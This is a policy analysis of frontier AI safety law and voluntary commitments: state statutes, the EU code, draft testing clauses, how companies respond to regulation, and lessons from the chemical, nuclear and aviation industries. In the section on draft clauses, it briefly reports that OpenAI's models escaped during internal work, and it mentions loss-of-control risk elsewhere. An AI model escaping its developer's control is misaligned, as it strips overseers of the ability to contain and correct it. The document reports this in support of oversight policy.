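*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to pass a law of this kind for large frontier developers and the first to require yearly independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when developers must start filing disclosure statements with the state and protecting whistleblowers. The framework and audit duties begin a year later. Congress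 could still override the law before these duties begin. A discussion draft from June 2026 would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years.

Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53 almost word for word, including the ten subjects of the framework. The main addition is the audit. The auditor must be competent and employ or contract with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

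The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor has to check whether the company followed the law and its own framework, but doesn't have to test a model, even though CSIS classes the audit requirement as a duty to use outside evaluators. A company whose framework doesn't commit to outside testing could therefore pass the audit without any. None of the three state laws requires anyone outside the company to test a model before its release.

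The auditor is also less independent than the phrase "third party" suggests. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so California's experts might have called it a second party. Nothing in the Act stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. A drafter could fix that fairly easily by requiring the state to approve the choice of auditor or the developer to explain any change.

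The Act resembles company practice here too. Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review of its procedures since at least May 2025, which suggests that at least one large developer thought an annual check was manageable. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that amendments to the bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications, what an audit must contain and how confidential material would be protected. Legislators also moved the date from 2027 to 2028.

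Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while the trade group Chamber of Progress attacked the audits as "all liability and no standards". The criticism is partly right. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no detailed standards of that kind exist yet for frontier AI. This gap matters less when auditing compliance than when judging whether a model is safe, because accountants and security auditors have long checked whether companies followed their written procedures.

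A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit thorough enough to catch cherry-picked results costs $1 million or more. A company that considered only money might therefore skip its first audit.

Anyone borrowing from the Act should work from the enacted text. CSIS says Illinois developers have 15 days to report most incidents and mentions penalties for auditors who break the rules, but the Act as passed allows 72 hours and penalises only developers.

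### A broad duty with a code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. It lets developers do the evaluation themselves. The code's Safety and Security chapter is stricter, because companies that sign it must bring in independent outside evaluators. Of the three forms, only the code currently makes outside testing of the model the default.

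CSIS describes two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find adequate experts.

The first exception, for similar models, is sensible for minor updates, since testing every small revision from scratch would take up the time of scarce testers. But the developer is the first to judge whether two models are similar, and a modest change, such as access to new tools, can make a familiar model much more dangerous. The second exception, for developers that can't find qualified testers, is hard to avoid while so few people can do the work. The code gives an open call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. But a developer could search honestly and still offer terms so poor that no good tester would apply, such as two days' access and a strict confidentiality agreement. A rule that copies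 this exception should require reasonable terms.

Industry objected that the code went beyond the Act, which is a serious legal point because a code shouldn't create new duties. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the code, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The EU's answer, in effect, is that signing is voluntary. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's four duties and show by other means that they do.

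The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The powers are four months old, so nobody knows yet how strictly officials will read the two exceptions.

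Other legislatures can rely on an existing code instead of writing their own. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as having met one of its duties if it had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. This would save companies from doing the same work twice. But EU officials could then change a developer's duties in Illinois by revising the code, so a state that takes this approach should specify a dated version.

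### What nine texts have in common

CSIS compared six state bills, the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine would have a developer write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the risks of its models and take measures to reduce them. The texts differ much more over what they cover:

- SB 1047 placed duties on companies that rent out computing power as well as on developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers.
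- The EU sets a lower computing threshold for its heaviest duties and can add a smaller model by name. SB 53's authors considered a slower version of that power and dropped it.
- The American bills deal with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by poorly supervised models, and most add loss of control. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.
- SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A disaster that killed 40 people and injured nobody else could fall below that line, but in the EU one death is enough for a "serious incident".

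The success of the modest bills shows a drafter only which clauses were acceptable to the people who could block a bill. CSIS itself calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator". If a bill starts with five duties and loses the two that companies most dislike, the other three will appear in later states' bills, even if the missing two would have prevented most of the harm. No legislature in the comparison had tested whether the surviving duties reduce risk, and the laws are too new for anyone to have found out since.

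The pattern is also tentative, because it rests on a handful of bills and Illinois is a partial exception. Illinois passed an audit duty that California had dropped ten months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, so it was hardly a defeat for the leading developers, but what was politically possible evidently changed within a year. The drafter shouldn't leave out outside testing only because it couldn't pass in 2025.

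### When "should" becomes "shall"

Whichever legal form the drafter picks, some of the text will come from documents that were not written as law. Adopting such text can go badly, as it did in 1971 at OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency. Congress wanted to protect workers quickly, so it let OSHA adopt existing national consensus standards as binding rules without the usual public consultation during the agency's first two years. Within about a month, OSHA used this power to turn a large body of voluntary standards into law.

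Private committees had written those standards for companies that were free to use their own judgement. The committees used "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but in some places OSHA changed "should" to "shall". In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper* (1977), a federal appeals court considered one such rule, on safe access to scaffolds. It held that OSHA could skip public consultation only if it adopted a standard as written. OSHA had turned a recommendation into a command without consulting the public, so the rule was unenforceable.

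OSHA had the opposite problem where it had kept "should", because employers could treat those rules as advice. In 1978 the agency revoked more than 900 provisions that it considered unnecessary or barely related to safety, and in 1984 it revoked many of the advisory ones. Other rules stayed in force for decades after the private bodies had updated the originals. Still, the shortcut gave workers some protection years before OSHA could have written its own rules.

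A legislature can write "shall" wherever it likes, so it doesn't have OSHA's legal problem, but it still has the practical one. Someone who writes "should" has usually not checked that everyone can always comply, because a reader with a good reason can ignore the advice. OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". If a drafter deletes those words, a developer that can't find an evaluator will break the law through no fault of its own, but keeping them lets a developer excuse itself whenever testing is inconvenient. For each hedge like this, the drafter has to make a decision that the company left open.

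| Company wording | What the drafter must decide | Possible legal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation "as appropriate" | Which models need it | "each new frontier model" |
| "When available and feasible" | What happens if nobody is available | "after a public search of 20 working days, the developer shall notify the agency" |
| "Aims to" inform the authorities | Whether failing to do so is a breach | "shall inform the agency within 72 hours" |

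Advice can stay in a statute if it is clearly labelled as advice. SB 53 provides that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures. This sentence may have little effect, but its meaning is clear enough that litigation over it is unlikely.

### The outside-testing duty in three forms

As a duty to publish and follow a framework, the clause could read:

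> A large frontier developer shall publish and comply with a framework that states whether independent evaluators will test each new frontier model before deployment, how many days they will have, which version they will receive, whether they may test it without its safeguards, and which findings would delay deployment. A change that weakens any of these statements takes effect 30 days after the developer publishes the change. With each new model, the developer shall publish the name of every outside evaluator it engaged, the dates of testing, the version tested, and any limit it placed on the evaluator's work or disclosures.

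The second paragraph restores the disclosure that California dropped. SB 53 lets a company change its promise first and announce the change later, and the 30-day delay prevents this. A developer could still answer that no outsider will test its models, so this version guarantees only information. It should be the easiest version to pass, and after a year or two legislators would have much better figures than the twelve invented ones on which the eight-day minimum is based.

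Fixed in statute, the duty could read:

> A large frontier developer must not deploy a new frontier model, or use it extensively within the company, until (a) an independent evaluator has had at least eight days' access to both the version intended for use and a version without safeguards, (b) the evaluator has reported in writing to the developer and the agency, and (c) the developer has answered each serious finding in writing. An evaluator is independent if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other and no payment depends on the result. If a public search of 20 working days, on reasonable terms, finds no qualified evaluator, the agency may appoint one or allow deployment on conditions. The agency must review the eight-day minimum every year and may raise it by regulation.

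The words about use within the company matter because, under SB 53, a developer deploys a model only when it makes it available to a third party, and not if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That exception is useful, since giving a model to testers doesn't count as deploying it. But a duty triggered only by deployment would let staff use an untested model for months, and OpenAI's models escaped during internal work. "Extensively" still needs a definition, perhaps a number of users or an amount of computation.

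This version requires the developer to respond to a bad result but doesn't stop the release. A stricter version could forbid deployment while a serious finding remains unresolved. The statute would then have to define "serious" and name someone to settle disputes, or a single hostile or mistaken evaluator could block a product indefinitely. This ban is also the provision most likely to keep the bill from passing, given that New York's legislators dropped their ban on deploying high-risk models.

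With a code, the statute itself can be short:

> A large frontier developer shall ensure that independent experts adequately evaluate each new frontier model before the developer deploys it or uses it extensively within the company. A developer that follows a code approved by the agency complies with this duty. Any other developer shall show the agency that its own method is at least as effective.

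The eight days, the definition of independence, the register of accepted methods and the exceptions would go into the code. The agency could then update them without a new law, which is a large advantage when methods go out of date in months. The phrase "at least as effective" prevents a company from getting an easier duty by refusing to sign.

The drawback is that a weak code would create a weak legal duty, and the companies with the most staff to send to drafting meetings would have the most influence over the code. A code also needs an office with enough experts to write it, judge the alternatives and resist pressure. The European Commission has such an office, but few American states could set one up quickly. A state without one would do better to put the minimum and the definition of independence in the statute, as in the second version, and leave only the testing methods to a code.

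## How companies respond when promises can become law

When a legislator introduces the outside-testing bill, developers will see that parts of it came from their own pledges and system cards. The next time they revise those documents, they may be more careful about what they offer.

A developer that expects its promises to become law can promise less, word its promises more vaguely, push for a rule that matches what it already does, or offer a promise in place of a law. There are recent examples of all four, but it is much harder to show that the prospect of a law caused them, because competition, cost or a sincere change of mind can lead to the same responses.

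### Promising less, or less clearly

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing is weak evidence that the law was the cause, because Anthropic blamed competition and had supported the bill.

Meta's choices are more suggestive. It signed the Seoul commitments, refused to sign the EU's code in 2025, and signed the White House accord in September 2026. The code helps officials judge whether a company is obeying a law, while the other two carry no penalties. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all three, and Meta may have objected to what the code required rather than to its link to the law.

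A researcher could test the idea by comparing companies on either side of SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. If the larger companies weakened their frameworks after January 2026 and similar smaller ones did not, the law would be a likely cause. But only about a dozen frameworks have been published, so one unusual company could change the result.

Vague pledges are common, but the reasons for their vagueness are hard to establish. In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the signatories will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". California had sued OpenAI over its public assurances less than three weeks earlier, and a lawyer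 worried about such suits could comfortably approve this wording. But negotiations had begun two months before the signing, and therefore before the suit, and joint pledges tend to be vague anyway.

### Shaping the rule

The evidence that companies try to shape rules is much better, because they often do it in writing. On 11 August 2025, while California's legislators were still working on SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements once it had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. This would have required almost nothing new of OpenAI, which already had a federal agreement and had announced the week before that it intended to sign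 the code.

Lehane argued that overlapping rules waste effort, that inconsistent state laws would help Chinese competitors, and that federal testers can use sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. The last point is a good reason for California to use federal test results, but it does little to justify waiving its other requirements, because an agreement to test for national security risks may not require a company to publish a framework or report an incident.

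The proposal also relied on a company's signature, but a company can sign a code and then break it. If one did, EU officials might act, but California would have given up its own power to do so. A state could avoid most of the duplication by accepting a document written for the EU as a company's state filing, while keeping the power to punish false statements in it. SB 53, which Newsom signed the following month, still required large developers to publish and follow frameworks, so OpenAI did not get the broad exemption it had asked for.

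Companies can also shape voluntary agreements. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pitched the White House accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it.

Companies that lobby over these rules may be acting in good faith. Someone who runs a testing programme will notice an unworkable clause sooner than a legislator will, and a company that likes its own practice may sincerely want everyone to adopt it. There is less evidence on how much the lobbying changes the rules, because nobody can see what legislators would have written without it.

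### When a promise is worth publishing

An invented example shows how a law's design can affect what companies promise. A developer is deciding whether to promise outside testers two weeks with every new model. Publishing nothing is worth zero to the company. Publishing and keeping the promise is worth 20, after costs, because customers and recruits like it. With probability *p*, the promise leads to a rule that costs the company 60, because the company can no longer change its mind and will face penalties for mistakes.

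If the rule binds only the publisher to its own text, publishing is worth 20 − 60*p* on average, which is positive when *p* is below 1/3. If the rule also binds rivals, they can no longer undercut the publisher by testing less. Suppose that is worth 25 to the publisher. Publishing is then worth 20 − 35*p* on average, which is positive when *p* is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

The company could also publish a vaguer promise, such as one to seek outside input "where appropriate". Suppose this promise is worth only 12 to the company, because it impresses fewer people, but a rule based on it would cost the company only 15.

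| What the company publishes | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 40% | *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm promise, rule binds only the publisher | 14 | 8 | −4 | −16 |
| Vague promise, rule binds only the publisher | 10.5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Firm promise, rule binds rivals too | 16.5 | 13 | 6 | −1 |

When the rule binds only the publisher, a vague promise becomes a better choice than a firm one once *p* passes about 18%, well below the level at which a firm promise becomes worse than silence. A drafter who watches only for companies that stop publishing would miss the shift to vague promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't stay silent, but they can still write vague promises.

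The example assumes that the company can estimate *p*, cares only about the average result, and earns the 20 whether or not a rule follows. Its most doubtful assumption is that silence prevents the rule. If there is a 30% chance that legislators will bind everyone even if the company stays silent, publishing is worthwhile as long as it raises that chance by less than 57 percentage points, so *p* could be as high as 87%.

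Drafters should put the same duty on all comparable developers and base its content as little as possible on what any one of them has published. Companies then have less to lose by making a firm promise. The numbers are made up, so the thresholds don't apply to real developers, but the direction of the effect should hold whenever a developer that publishes a commitment benefits from having its rivals bound.

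### What happened in the chemical industry

There is little data on whether AI developers' promises change their behaviour, but economists have closely studied an older case in the chemical industry. Public opinion of American chemical companies fell sharply in the 1980s, partly because of the Bhopal disaster. In October 1989 their main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme contained more than 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

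The programme was lenient. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say by how much, so a company could arguably comply by making a trivial cut, such as using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outside check was required. The association had never expelled a company for falling short.

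In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used emissions reports that plants had to file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry branch. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type. They could then see whether members' plants improved from year to year relative to similar plants.

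Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved no faster. In the simpler version of the analysis, they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between individual firms and plants, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that version relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a trade association that pointed only to its members' progress could have made the programme look very successful.

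King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined and then did so little because membership worked as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one, so both benefited from the programme's good name. An AI pledge could work the same way if every signatory gets the same praise.

Later research is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership cut accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%, though a second method gave a much smaller reduction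 of 0.66 per 100 plants.

One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and can kill its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, voluntary AI commitments should work better against dangers that hurt the developer directly, such as the theft of model weights, than against harm to the public. This is a guess from one industry, but it suggests that drafters should be least willing to rely on promises when other people would bear most of the harm.

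### Do outside checks fix it?

The obvious fix is independent inspection. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the chemical industry, after some initial resistance, responded constructively to the study by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members. He thought newer research seemed to show that these changes had helped.

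Studies of certification itself, which became mandatory for members in 2005, are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents over the same years.

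These results do not rule out a small benefit from certification, but they give reason to doubt that audits can make up for a commitment that requires too little.

### Why nuclear power and aviation did better

Voluntary bodies have a better reputation in two other dangerous industries, aviation and nuclear power. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), a study from Oxford, draws four lessons from each. It describes industry consortia as key to improving safety in both industries and suggests that similar groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, could be useful in AI. Its evidence comes from regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories.

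That kind of evidence helps explain how an industry body works, but comparing members with non-members can better isolate the body's effect. Both industries also had strong government regulators, which may deserve some of the credit.

King and Lenox also discuss the nuclear industry, drawing on the scholar Joseph Rees. Rees considered the American operators' industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited how hard they competed. Above all, it had a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Institute twice gave the Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown.

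A nuclear operator that ignored its peers could therefore have its plant shut down temporarily, while a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care risked only embarrassment in front of its peers. King and Lenox tentatively conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who can see what companies do and have no stake in the result. Aviation has another advantage, because an airline that neglects safety can lose its own aircraft, passengers and customers in a single crash.

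Frontier AI has few companies, as nuclear power did, but they compete fiercely. A serious incident at one developer can damage trust in all of them, which gives them a reason to watch each other. But Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when a failure harms the whole industry, each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. The European Commission, which can inspect models and fine developers, is the closest AI has to a regulator that backs self-regulation with the threat of enforcement. No American federal agency has comparable powers over frontier models.

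### The Joint Commitment

The White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is the clearest recent case of promises standing in for law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that the text runs to fewer than 400 words. The signatories agreed in December to dates for its four commitments, which Stan lists:

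| Commitment | Date | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Plan by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January | Each company sets its own standards |
| An internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December | How much authority the team has |
| An independent external auditor | Hired by 31 December | When the audit ends |
| A board committee to review compliance | "Aim to" meet by 31 January | Whether it meets by then |

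Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no announced means of enforcement. LaCasse describes the December deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them. However, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that leaders of the government task force overseeing the accord warned developers in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action." They discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

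The best argument for the accord is that companies reached it while Congress was at an impasse on AI legislation. President Trump opposed legislation, and the Speaker of the House said that consensus was elusive and that technology had overtaken an earlier set of proposals. Six competitors accepted the same four steps at once, including Meta, which had refused the EU's code. That should ease each company's fear that being careful will put it behind its rivals. A short voluntary text is also easy to change if it turns out badly. RAND warns that overly strict security rules could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

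Critics doubt that companies will keep these commitments when doing so becomes expensive. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. The chemical industry's record supports him on the need for penalties. The accord requires outside auditors, which makes it more like the later version of the industry's Responsible Care program than the original, but certification under that later version had no measurable effect on members' emissions or accidents.

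It is less clear that the accord has displaced a law. The president already opposed federal legislation, so Congress might have passed nothing anyway. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the accord also leaves room for a later law. Two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since published their own ideas for regulation. The test will come in the next Congress, when legislators propose a duty that the accord already covers. Companies will be using the accord as a substitute for law if they say it makes the duty unnecessary, but it will have worked as a first draft if they support a duty with the same content and a penalty attached.

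A drafter can prepare for that argument by asking each signatory in January for its internal standards, its auditor's name and the scope of the audit. A company that has kept its promises should be able to answer easily.

### Britain puts principles first

Britain has also put off a law, though for a different reason. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks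 and beneficial use.

This order has some merit. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a strict British law might lead some of them to release their models in Britain later or not at all. An agreement among the G20 would reach far more of the competing companies. If the principles came first, Britain would also be less likely to pass a law it soon had to rewrite.

The drawback of waiting for a G20 agreement is delay. Its members disagree about much of AI policy, and any wording they all accept may be no firmer than that of Seoul or Dumfries House. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all legislated without waiting for a global agreement. Britain could draft a bill while it negotiates, with a clause letting ministers adjust the duties to match any later agreement. Publishing the draft might also help the negotiations by showing other governments what Britain thinks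 "independent checks" should mean in practice.

### Making firm promises safer to make

A legislature can write the law so that clear promises put companies at less of a disadvantage. Several remedies would help, though each can create new problems.

Requiring minimum contents addresses vagueness. For example, the framework version of the outside-testing clause requires developers to state how many days testers will have and which version of the model they will receive. The company in the invented example could then no longer make the vague promise. However, companies may treat the list as complete and drop anything not on it.

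Requiring notice and written reasons makes it harder for a company to weaken its framework quietly. A waiting period gives staff, customers and legislators time to object, and written reasons show whether the company is blaming cost, competition or new evidence. But cautious companies will be slower to make promises that are hard to withdraw. The law could allow for this by letting developers label a new practice as a trial with a fixed end date, after which it lapses without notice. A developer could then spend a year trying out a 30-day testing period without having to continue it. The label should be available only for practices that go beyond the legal minimum, because companies would otherwise overuse it.

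Common duties have the strongest case, both in the example and in the history of nuclear power, where every operator faced the same regulator. They also address Anthropic's complaint that one company cannot hold back alone. But while part of the publisher's benefit of 25 in the example could come from safer competition, part could come from imposing costs that a smaller rival can't afford. A large developer might promise something expensive because it hopes legislators will require it of everyone. Before making such a promise binding, the drafter should ask smaller developers what it would cost them.

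Protection for candid disclosure would help with problems that only the company can see. If reporting a failed test leads straight to a fine, the safest course for a company is to test less. A law could bar regulators from basing a penalty on a prompt, honest report, while still letting them punish late reports, false reports and the underlying harm. In its October warning, the task force similarly objected to delay and poor correction rather than to reporting itself. The protection must stay narrow, because if it covered the facts as well as the report, a developer could shield itself from a lawsuit by confessing first.

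Fixed review dates weaken the link between one company's promise and the next rule. If the agency reviews the eight-day minimum every year, regardless of what developers have published, a company that offers 20 days is not the obvious cause of a stricter rule. Developers might still hold back improvements before a review for fear of raising the average. The agency can reduce that temptation by relying mainly on testers' records and less on how many days the most generous companies allowed.
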